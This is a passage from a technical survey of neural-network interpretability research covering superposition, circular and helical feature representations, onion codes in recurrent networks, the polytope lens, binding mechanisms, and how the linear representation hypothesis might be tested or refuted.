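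The features in most of these experiments are independent, but real features often occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that the toy model puts correlated features at right angles when there is room. With less room it puts them side by side, and with still less it may merge them into one direction. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions, because a ReLU can then remove their interference. The pentagon shows why these arrangements are useful, because neighbours A and B raise each other's readings, while B and E lower each other's.

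Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that correlated features can make interference an important part of the reading. In the simplest case, f₁ and f₂ are always equal and share one dimension, each with weight 0.71. The reading of f₁ is then

0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂ = f₁.

Half of the correct answer comes from interference, and even a linear reader recovers both features perfectly. The result about d − m features doesn't apply here because it assumes the features are uncorrelated. But if f₁ occurs alone, both readings are 0.5, which is too low for f₁ and should be 0 for the other feature.

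To study realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained the toy model on data recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text. Words with related meanings formed clusters, and the months formed a circle that reflected how often they occur together. "December" added to the reading of "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months almost cancelled out. A linear reader explained 98% of the variance of the month features. The paper's definition of superposition counts any nonzero overlap, so these results don't show that the months interfered strongly.

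Recovering the word "Beatles" depended more heavily on context. The model barely recovered it when it was the only active word, but explained more than half of its variance across whole passages. The surrounding words improved the reading in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". The ReLU and a negative bias prevented many false readings in similar passages without the word. This reading is partly a guess from context, so a later neuron that uses it responds both to the word and to passages that look as if they mention the Beatles.

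Prieto and colleagues found that this arrangement is more common when the layer is very narrow or when training penalises large weights. For a ReLU to remove the interference, each of the d directions needs a length of about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about d. If the model relies on correlations instead, the total can be as low as m. In a test with 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, the model arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had 6 to 10, and all at right angles to each other when it had 12.

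### Measuring superposition

If the directions are known, Elhage and colleagues measure the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives:

Dᵢ = |aᵢ|² / (sum over all j of (âᵢ·aⱼ)²),

where âᵢ is aᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others gets 1, each member of an opposite pair gets ½, and each feature in the pentagon gets 2/5. In toy models with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the average stayed near ½ over a wide range of sparsities, because most of the stored features formed opposite pairs.

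*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calls the same quantity capacity. Shi and colleagues explain that the features' total capacity can't exceed the number of dimensions. They also describe the 2022 paper's finding that, in its toy model, sharing a dimension among features can be optimal only if the features' kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature's value divided by the square of its average squared value. If a feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability when active and 0 otherwise, its kurtosis is 1/p, where p is the probability that it is active, so sharing can be optimal only if the feature is active less than a third of the time.

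The fraction Dᵢ describes the geometry but not whether a reader can recover the feature. Shi and colleagues propose counting how many overlapping features a given type of reader can recover per dimension. For the number h = f₁ − f₂, this count approaches its maximum of 2 for ReLU readers when both features are rare. It is 0 for linear readers if they must explain more than half of each feature's variance.

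In a trained network, the features and their directions are usually unknown. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active directions out of a large learned set. They then calculate each direction's share pᵢ of the total activation and combine the shares into an effective number of features:

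F = exp(−(sum over i of pᵢ log pᵢ)).

Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. Four directions with equal shares give F = 4, so the measure is 2 in a layer with two neurons. If the shares are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, F is about 3.4 and the measure is about 1.7. In 100 toy models, the measure correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the models' weights.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons needed to represent the features without interference, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose five features share two neurons, and one feature accounts for 90% of the activation while the others account for 2.5% each. F is then about 1.6 and the measure is 0.8, which suggests no superposition, even though five directions in two dimensions have to overlap. F can also be too high, because it rises if the sparse autoencoder splits one feature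 into several directions, even when the network hasn't changed.

According to the paper, its numbers are more useful for comparisons than as literal counts. For one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, the number of effective features is 5,600 in the text and 10,000 in a figure caption. In one comparison, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the effective number of features by up to half. This fits the idea that storing each feature in several neurons leaves less room for other features. Dropout can therefore make neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition.

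Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to them more than tripled as superposition formed, because an attacker can activate many features that each add a little interference to the same reading. They predicted that making a network more robust would reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this by training image classifiers on adversarial examples. The effective number of features fell by up to 60% in tasks with ten classes, but as much as doubled in tasks with two. The increase is evidence that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. It doesn't show that the features' directions overlapped more, because the effective number depends only on how evenly activation is distributed among features.

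## The case that some features need several dimensions

In most of the examples so far, each feature had a single value along a single direction. Some properties don't fit that pattern well. If a layer stored the day of the week as a number from 1 to 7, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, even though Monday follows Sunday. Placing the days around a circle keeps Monday and Sunday adjacent, but a circle needs two dimensions. Some researchers argue that language models store certain features as circles, helices or other curved shapes, and that splitting such a shape into separate directions misdescribes it.

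### How a neuron reads a circle

Suppose a layer stores the day as the point (cos θ, sin θ), with the seven days evenly spaced about 51.4° apart. A neuron aimed at the angle φ has the weights (cos φ, sin φ), so its pre-activation is

z = cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ + b = cos(θ − φ) + b.

For a neuron aimed at Tuesday, the weighted sum is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, −0.22 for Sunday and Thursday, and −0.90 for Friday and Saturday. With b = −0.8, the pre-activation is 0.2 for Tuesday and negative for every other day, so a single ReLU neuron can pick out one day. It can also pick out adjacent days. If we aim it halfway between Saturday and Sunday and set b to −0.5, it responds only to those two days.

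When the days of the week lie on a circle in a plane, a single neuron can't pick out only Monday and Wednesday. The neuron's threshold is a straight line across the plane, and a line crosses a circle at most twice, so the days on each side of it are always consecutive. Two neurons can pick out both days, one for each, if the next layer adds their outputs.

The bias also works only if the circle stays roughly the same size. If its radius is r, the Tuesday neuron's pre-activation is r·cos(θ − φ) − 0.8. The neuron misses Tuesday when r is below 0.8, and also responds to Monday and Wednesday when r is above about 1.28.

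### When a feature is irreducible

You can describe any circle with two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, and give each its own direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a test for whether such a split is meaningful. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions:

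- Separable: a and b are statistically independent. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- Mixture: some share of the inputs lies in fewer dimensions, with b equal to zero, and the rest lies elsewhere. Their example is a code that gives each breed of dog its own axis.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. A continuous circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates are uncorrelated, but they aren't independent, because cos θ = 1 forces sin θ to be 0, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent.

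Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two parts that any rotation can achieve. The mixture index is the largest share of points for which a single weighted sum of the coordinates, plus a constant, is close to zero. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the separability index was 0.95 bits and the mixture index was 0.475.

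If the model represents the days as seven exact points, the weekday feature counts as a mixture under the exact definition, because a one-dimensional line passes through any two of the points. The feature is therefore irreducible in the strict sense only if the model also uses the arcs between the days.

### The circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders and plotting the activations reconstructed from each group. In GPT-2, the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. In Mistral 7B, the days and months did. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. Another way of combining them put the months 105th, so the scores are better at narrowing a search than at identifying circles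 by themselves.

To see whether models use the circles, they asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Days correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can hardly do the task, so a circle's presence doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

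For the other two models, they trained a linear probe to map the vector at the day's token onto a circle. They then moved the point to a different day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole vector from a prompt about the other day. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new day's answer scored an average of 2.58 higher than the original answer, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1. When they tried points across the whole plane, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

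So later layers can read the day named in the prompt from the circle alone. The experiment doesn't show how the model then adds two days.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe the vector for a number a as a weighted combination of a itself and the pairs

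cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The sine and cosine pair for T = 10 places numbers on a circle according to their last digit, so 18 and 28 share a point. Together with the linear part, the circles form what the paper calls a generalised helix. The part with period 2 needs only one direction, because for whole numbers its sine is always zero and its cosine is 1 or −1.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" ran GPT-J on a sum, replaced the vector for the first number with one fitted to a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The different number's real vector raised the score by 8.34, a helix fit by 7.21, a fit using the nine leading principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial fit by 3.09. The helix did worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the vectors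 probably contain structure beyond the helix that those tasks use.

The paper also examined pre-activations directly. Each important neuron's pre-activation was roughly a sum of straight-line terms and terms of the form

c·cos(2π(t − d)/T),

where t is a, b or a + b. This is the formula for reading a circle, with the neuron aimed at the angle 2πd/T. Using only the most important 1% of neurons, the fitted pre-activations gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones.

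Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating the circles that represent one number by the angle that represents the other, like the hand of a clock. One way to do this uses the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which requires products that a weighted sum can't compute. They found layers that convert the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, but couldn't isolate the step that does this.

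*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by turning the month circle. Both inputs meet at layer 18, but the month circle appears at the answer position only in layers 22 to 25. Copying the relevant part of the vector for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying from the months question into an addition problem tended to produce 14. Even for questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied part gave the right sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases.

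Most of this computation happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons are gated, and about 17 of them use one of their two weighted sums for the month, day or hour and the other for the amount to add.

This result rules out the simplest account of what the circle is for, at least in this model. It doesn't contradict the experiment by Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the day's own token, before any addition. The result also adds support for circular features in general, because the 28 neurons write to circles with periods such as 5 and 10. But Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge these circles tenfold to change the model's answer, which suggests that later layers also rely on something else.

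### Why a curve might bend into further dimensions

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) offer a general reason for curved features in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (a manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface). They argue that bending a curve through more dimensions lets a single weighted sum compute more functions of the feature.

Suppose a feature z ranges from 0 to 1. If a layer stores it along a straight line, a ReLU neuron can respond to high values or to low values, but not only to those in the middle. If the layer instead stores (z, z²), a single neuron with weights (1, −1) and a bias of −0.2 responds only to values in the middle, because z − z² is 0.25 at z = ½ and 0 at both ends.

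The same trick lets a neuron pick out Monday and Wednesday without Tuesday. Suppose the layer also holds cos 2θ and sin 2θ, with θ measured from Tuesday. The weighted sum cos θ − 0.6 cos 2θ is 0.76 for Monday and Wednesday, 0.40 for Tuesday and at most 0.32 for the other days, so with a bias of −0.5 the pre-activation is positive only for Monday and Wednesday. In Mistral 7B, Modell and colleagues found that the circles for days and months bend through a third dimension, which a two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

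They also explain what distance along such a curve might mean. Suppose that, for nearby values of a feature, the cosine between their vectors is g(d²), where d is the distance between the values and g is a smooth function that is decreasing at zero. They prove that the length of a path along the curve is then √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the matching path through the feature's values. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around an exact circle, this factor is 2π/7, or about 0.90 per day. Consistent with this general picture, the order of GPT-2's vectors for the years 1900 to 1999 along the curve matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99.

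However, the theorem concerns paths, which need intermediate values. If the day of the week has only seven values, there is no path from Monday to Tuesday to measure.

Most of the known examples are curves or flat surfaces. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports a sphere in Mistral Large 2, based on 38 objects in the night sky, and claims that this sphere is the first curved feature of more than one dimension that doesn't break down into simpler ones.

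### Addition and scaling

Lee and colleagues list circles and helices among the counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks store every feature as a direction. Chris Olah, of Anthropic's interpretability team, took a different view in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), replying to an early version of the paper by Engels and colleagues. He wrote that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-wrote, had combined two claims. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly, which he considers much more important and which has two parts:

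- Addition: when several features are present, the layer holds the sum of their vectors.
- Scaling: making a feature more intense makes its vector longer without changing its direction.

A circle can have both properties. Its plane can be at or near right angles to the directions of other features, so that the day adds to the rest of the vector. A stronger Tuesday lies further out along the same ray from the centre. Each ray then acts as a one-dimensional feature, which explains why linear probes and added vectors still work. Engels and colleagues accept this distinction in the published version, where they call their circles linear because each lies in a small flat subspace, and non-linear because this subspace has more than one dimension.

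Much of the disagreement was therefore about words, but two factual questions remain. The first is whether a circle of days is a single feature or just seven separate directions. Olah suggests that continuity would favour a single feature, for example if the model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. The second is whether networks ever use codes without these two properties. If they do, Olah says, researchers must return to basic questions such as how to interpret weights.

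### A ring or seven points

Points arranged in a circle are weak evidence of a single two-dimensional feature. In the toy model of superposition, five unrelated features formed a pentagon when they had to share a plane. Finding the days of the week in calendar order isn't conclusive either. Prieto and colleagues' toy model placed the months in a circle because of how often their names occur together.

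Engels and colleagues used phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday" to test whether the circle of weekdays is continuous. In Mistral 7B, the vectors shifted towards Monday and Wednesday respectively, as expected if it is. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that they mean anything. With explicit clock times, the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases with no connection to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

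They then tested whether the model uses a position between two days on the circle as a time of day. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day's vector halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. They also took a direction outside the circle's plane from the difference between late and early phrases. Equally large changes along that direction moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model stores the time of day mostly outside the weekday circle.

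Uncertainty between days didn't produce vectors along the arcs either. In prompts of the form "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vector stayed near the ray for one of the days and moved an average of 21% to 27% closer to the centre as the two became equally likely. In the earlier example with a radius of 1, shrinking the radius by more than 20% would switch off the Tuesday neuron.

Finally, Gupta and colleagues moved the day's vector around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. Later layers and the predictions changed little near each day and quickly in between. Seven ReLU neurons like the Tuesday neuron would show a similar pattern. At Tuesday the neighbours' neurons are off, and the Tuesday neuron's reading barely changes because a cosine is flat at its peak. This doesn't explain why Llama's later layers were also less sensitive near the days to changes in other directions.

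These results make seven separate states more plausible than a continuous ring for the days of the week. They are weaker evidence about curved features in general, because the days are a discrete set and the paper leaves continuous properties such as colour for future work. Part of the step-like response also comes from the scores of the weekday words. Numbers may be different. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix also worked for whole numbers they had left out of the fit, although this doesn't test the points between whole numbers.

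### Codes that use size

A code that uses the size of a vector would break the rule about scaling. Suppose a token's vector a appears with length ¼, ½ or 1, depending on the token's position in a sequence. A neuron's weighted sum is then a constant times the length s, so a threshold can separate the largest or the smallest value from the others but can't isolate the middle one. Two ReLU neurons can, because

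ReLU(s − ¼) − 1.5·ReLU(s − ½)

gives 0, ¼ and 0 for the three lengths.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues found such a code in small recurrent networks (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single vector that holds everything it keeps from earlier tokens. Theirs used gated recurrent units, whose gates control how much each new token changes that vector. They trained the networks to repeat a random sequence of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. Networks with vectors of 48 to 1,024 numbers all learned the task, with accuracies from 95% to 100%.

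The small networks add up the tokens' vectors, with a smaller scale for each later position. For example, let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), with scales 1, ½ and ¼. The sequence A, B, A becomes

(1, 0) + (0, ½) + (¼, 0) = (1.25, 0.5).

The larger entry shows that the first token is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.25, 0.5), so the next is B, and subtracting (0, 0.5) leaves (0.25, 0), so the last is A. The network does something similar when it repeats the sequence. Each token it outputs becomes its next input, so it can remove that token from the vector. The paper compares this to peeling an onion.

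To test this explanation, Csordás and colleagues edited the stored vector to change chosen tokens and checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence. They tried three assumptions: that each position has its own subspace, that each pair of neighbouring tokens does, or that position determines scale. Success rates depended on the size of the network:

| Numbers in the vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scale per position |
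|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Edits based on scale also worked in the large networks, which do have separate subspaces, so the success of these edits alone doesn't prove that a network uses the onion code. The failure of the other two methods in the small networks is stronger evidence. Size alone doesn't explain that failure, because the search for subspaces succeeded on small networks trained without their own outputs as inputs. In the networks with 64 numbers, ordinary linear and non-linear probes also failed to recover the sequence all at once, but probes that removed one token at a time succeeded.

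The code in the simplified example still meets the first section's definition of linear representation, because "B in position 2" always adds (0, ½) and the stored vector is the sum of these contributions. But the code lacks linear access, because B's vectors for different positions all point in the same direction. In Olah's terms, it satisfies addition but not scaling, since doubling the vector for "B in position 3" gives "B in position 2" instead of a more intense version of the same feature.

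Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, which is a lot to fit into 64 dimensions when up to nine are present at once. The onion code needs only 30 directions. But it only suits tasks that read a sequence in order or in reverse, and Csordás and colleagues did not test whether transformers learn it. Transformers have less need for it because they keep a separate vector for each token, which attention can fetch directly.

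## The case that directions are the wrong unit of analysis

Researchers found circles and onion codes, which showed that a single direction isn't enough for some features, but they still looked for each feature somewhere in the activation vector. Other critics doubt that such a search can fully explain a network. A network may follow a rule without storing it as a feature, a direction may mean different things in different places, and a sum of directions doesn't record which features belong to the same object.

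### Some features or all of them

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, distinguished two forms of the linear representation hypothesis in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The weak form is that networks represent some features as directions, and the strong form is that they represent every feature they use that way. Smith considers the weak form well supported, but finding more features that are represented as directions doesn't establish the strong form, particularly if researchers mostly look for directions.

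One proposed safety method is to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. Such a list describes the whole model only if the strong form is true. The method also needs each direction to have one meaning that people can understand, which Smith treats as a separate assumption. For example, a network might have a direction that counts how often it has repeated some internal step. The count would match nothing in the text, so its meaning would be hard to work out from the inputs that activate the direction.

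Smith's main argument against the strong form comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it, such as a variable, stands for it. A system represents something tacitly if it behaves accordingly but no part of it stands for that thing. A ReLU network can output the larger of two numbers by computing x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). It follows the rule "choose the larger number", but no neuron's value stands for the rule. The rule is in the weights, which are the same for every input, so no direction in the activation vectors varies with it.

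Some knowledge has to be tacit. If a chess player chooses a move by consulting a mental picture of the board, something still has to choose the move from that picture, and consulting a further picture would raise the same question. Smith also gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It may choose one move over another because the search found that the move led to better positions. The program then represents its decision explicitly, but perhaps not the reason for it.

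This argument doesn't show how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit. AlphaZero's search runs its network many times, while a transformer predicts each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. He uses the example only to show that tacit computation is possible. He also accepts that researchers can find examples of worrying behaviour without the strong form. They need it only to guarantee that they have missed nothing.

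*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) shows that models can perform equally well with and without a particular explicit variable. Li and Webb trained small transformers on sequences of arbitrary tokens. Each sequence contained one example of the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two tokens that the model had to complete with the same pattern. To test for a variable that represents the pattern, they edited the vector at the example's third token, subtracting the average vector for one pattern and adding the average for the other.

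When every token could appear as A or B in training, this edit switched 98% of answers to the other pattern. The edit almost never worked when each token appeared only as A or only as B, although the models were still almost perfectly accurate on new sequences of the same kind. These models could succeed by learning which role each token plays. The failed edit rules out only one kind of explicit variable, but it shows that good performance isn't evidence of that variable.

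In a later review of his post, Smith wrote that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He now thinks one objection probably always ruled out versions in which every direction has a single human meaning. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still need to explain how the feature understands the concept. His conclusion seems too strong, because a direction doesn't have to understand anything. It can get its meaning from the inputs that activate it and from how later layers use it, which is close to Smith's own view that representations get their meaning from their function. He finds the claim about directions alone more defensible, though he still doubts it.

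*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly calls the strongest version of the claim that features are directions almost certainly false for transformers, but accepts that directions approximate some features well over a useful range. Prieto and colleagues, whose toy model placed the months in a circle, find circles less convincing as counterexamples, but they accept that features whose values are coordinates, such as the cosine of an angle, may break the rules for addition and scaling.

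### Regions instead of directions

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues start from the fact that each ReLU neuron is either on or off. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the next layer combines their outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 1), y = h₁ − 3h₂.

The lines x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 divide the plane into four regions. Within each one, the network is a single affine map, which means a weighted sum plus a constant:

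| Neurons that are on | Region | Output y | Effect of adding (0.2, 0.1) within the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | x₁ > 1, x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − 1 | +0.2 |
| Second only | x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ > 1 | 3 − 3x₂ | −0.3 |
| Both | x₁ > 1, x₂ > 1 | x₁ − 3x₂ + 2 | −0.1 |

The same direction raises the output in one region, lowers it in two and has no effect in the fourth. Lengthening a vector can also change the output. The vectors (1, 0.5), (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 3) all point the same way, but their outputs are 0, 1, 0 and −1. If length expressed only a feature's intensity, lengthening the vector should not change the output's sign.

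Black and colleagues call the regions polytopes, a general name for flat-sided shapes, and identify each by the list of neurons that are on. With N neurons there can be up to 2^N such lists. Two regions that share a boundary differ in only one neuron, so their affine maps are usually similar unless that neuron has large weights. The proposed unit of meaning is therefore a group of neighbouring regions with similar maps. (With GELU, neurons switch on gradually, so the regions have no sharp boundaries.)

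To show that the length of an activation vector matters in a real network, Black and colleagues scaled up a hidden layer's activations in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The network then classified an image of a cougar as a cheetah.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" predicts that small areas of activation space have a single meaning even where a direction has several. When the paper grouped nearby activation vectors in InceptionV1 and GPT-2, most groups did have one meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Grouping inputs only by which neurons were on also produced meaningful groups. But these results are weak evidence for regions, since any network that treats similar vectors similarly should produce such groups. The paper also used a standard method to search one GPT-2 layer for 64 directions, and these were largely single-meaning too.

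The second prediction was that networks place more boundaries between different classes than within a class. To measure boundary density for a pair of images, the researchers counted the neurons that were on for one image and off for the other, then divided by the distance between the two activation vectors. In the trained network, the density was higher for images of different classes. The difference was small but statistically very clear, and it grew towards the output. An untrained network did not have a higher density between classes.

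They also expected the predicted class to change where a lengthening vector crosses many boundaries, but it mostly didn't. The boundaries were densest about halfway between the origin and the activation vector, and many class changes happened much further out, where there were few boundaries. The two-neuron example shows how this can happen. A vector lengthened past (2, 1) in the same direction crosses no more boundaries, but its output still changes sign at (4, 2), because the constant in x₁ − 3x₂ + 2 matters less as the vector grows.

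Defenders of directions can point out that even a ReLU network with random weights has regions, so the existence of regions isn't evidence that they are meaningful. Their view also doesn't require the whole network to be linear, because the activation functions can turn one layer's meaningful directions into new ones in the next layer. In transformers, normalisation also weakens the argument about length, because (2, 1) and (6, 3) are identical after it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* mentions normalisation as a possible reason for networks to tend to use directions. However, normalisation doesn't remove the regions, because adding one feature to another can still move the vector across a boundary.

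Another advantage of directions is that they can be combined. A layer can represent a sunny day and a duck by adding two vectors, but nobody has a comparable rule for regions. Black and colleagues admit this and say they aren't sure the gains outweigh the drawbacks. Their best remaining argument is that a complete list of directions wouldn't be enough to predict which neurons respond. Each combination of features produces its own interference, as B and E did in the pentagon, so you still have to calculate which pre-activations are positive. They suggest combining the two descriptions.

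### Which colour goes with which shape

Suppose a layer represents a red circle and a blue square by adding up the directions for red, circle, blue and square. A blue circle and a red square give exactly the same sum. No reader can tell the two scenes apart from this vector, whatever its activation function and however many neurons it has. This is the binding problem. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas survey ways in which a network could solve it:

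| Mechanism | How it binds x to y | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix binding | Stores Ax + By, with two fixed matrices A and B | One weighted sum per feature of x or y |
| Pointer | Adds the position of y's token to x's vector | Attention that fetches y from that position |
| Identifier | Gives the tokens for x and y similar labels | A comparison between two tokens |
| Tensor binding | Stores every product of an entry of x and an entry of y | One weighted sum to check a given pair, or multiplication by x to find y |
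| Binary binding | Takes the exclusive-or of x and a reshuffled y, entry by entry | One of the two vectors, and another exclusive-or for each entry |

With matrix binding, the layer in the example would hold A(red + circle) + B(blue + square). "Red" then has one direction as a property of the first object and another as a property of the second, and a neuron can read either with a weighted sum. In many dimensions, random matrices make these directions nearly perpendicular, but there are twice as many of them, which increases interference. A catalogue of the layer would also list "red" twice. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features.

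Even when matrix binding makes the information available, one neuron can't always compute whether the red object is the circle. If every scene has one red and one blue object, and one circle and one square, then "the red object is the circle" is true when the first object is both red and a circle, or neither. This is exclusive-or with the outputs reversed, so computing it takes at least two ReLU neurons.

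Tensor binding computes the pairings between features in advance by multiplying their vectors. Let red and circle both be (1, 0), and blue and square both be (0, 1), with colour and shape in separate vectors. Adding the products for a red circle and a blue square gives a table with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while a red square and a blue circle give (0, 1) and (1, 0). The first entry alone shows whether there is a red circle. However, the table can become very large, since 1,000 features form a million ordered pairs. Squeezing the products into fewer dimensions creates interference, and many pairs may be too rare for researchers to discover.

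Pointers and identifiers are harder to describe with directions. A neuron that reads a pointer gets the location of information but not its content, so pointers are useful mainly to attention. Identifiers can be arbitrary in each text, as long as bound tokens have similar ones and unrelated tokens have different ones. A probe trained across many texts may then find no stable direction for a relation, because the relation is the match between two vectors.

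Language models seem to use several of these ideas together. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. If a list includes "Ann loves pie", a model could answer "Who loves pie?" by using Ann's position in the list, searching for the name bound to "pie", or following a direct pointer to "Ann". The models mixed all three. Position worked well near the beginning and end of the context but was unreliable in the middle.

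Li and Webb also found that a form of identifier emerged when they trained networks to bind entities to attributes, depending on how diverse the training data was. Signs of it appeared even in networks without attention. In their pattern-completion task, adding a fixed vector swapped the two roles, so a network can use directions as part of a binding mechanism.

Binding doesn't refute the view that features are directions, because matrix and tensor binding are still sums of directions if "red, first object" or "red circle" counts as a feature. But counting such combinations as features makes the list of features much longer, and a list of directions for each token still leaves out relations that exist only between tokens.

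### What would refute the hypothesis

If researchers can always add features such as "red circle" to the list, it is unclear what the hypothesis rules out. Lee and colleagues argue that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can say that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some" features. A single counterexample should refute the strong form, but its defenders can reply that the network uses other directions that humans haven't learned to interpret.

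Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. Let x be the layer's activation vector for an input and y the correct value of the feature. The feature is linearly represented if some weights W and bias b satisfy

average over the dataset of ℓ(Wx + b, y) ≤ ε,

where ℓ measures the error of a prediction and ε is the largest average error allowed.

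In the Othello results, whether a feature counts as linearly represented depends on how the feature is defined and on the choice of ε. At point 4 in the model, "mine, yours, empty" is linearly represented even with ε = 0.1, while "black, white, empty" is linearly represented with ε = 0.3 but not with 0.1. Names of features can mislead too. Lee and colleagues point out that one study of gender changes "king" to "queen", while another looks at gender bias in sentences about nurses, so success in one doesn't imply success in the other.

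Each of these precise claims covers only one case. Researchers can't test every feature, and new models keep replacing the ones they have tested. But a general claim can be about a specific kind of feature, rather than "some" or "all" features. For example, Merullo and colleagues found that linear maps work better for facts that appear often in the training data. This suggests which untested relations should have a linear map, and further experiments could show that prediction is wrong.

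### Changes of coordinates

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) adds that a claim should state which changes of coordinates leave it true. If we double the second entry of every activation vector and halve the weights that read it, the activations change but every pre-activation computed from them stays the same.

In the first section's example, "cat" had the representation direction (1, 0) and the readout direction (1, −1), and "happy" had the representation direction (1, 1). Doubling the second entry turns (5, 3) into (5, 6) and the representation direction for "happy" into (1, 2). The readout direction for "cat" has to become (1, −½) to keep giving 5 − 3 = 2. Representation directions and readout directions therefore change in opposite ways. The cosine between the two directions for "cat" rises from 0.71 to 0.89, so a comparison between a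 probe and a steering vector depends partly on the coordinates.

Yao and colleagues compare three sets of changes. Rotations and shifts preserve distances and angles. If we also allow uniform scaling, angles survive but distances don't. If we allow any reversible linear map plus a shift, the changes still preserve which points lie on a line and how many dimensions a set of points spans. A claim is stronger if it survives a larger set of changes. For example, if an exact linear readout with a bias exists, one will still exist after any of these changes. Under the largest set, a circle of weekdays may become an ellipse, but the days stay in the same order around it.

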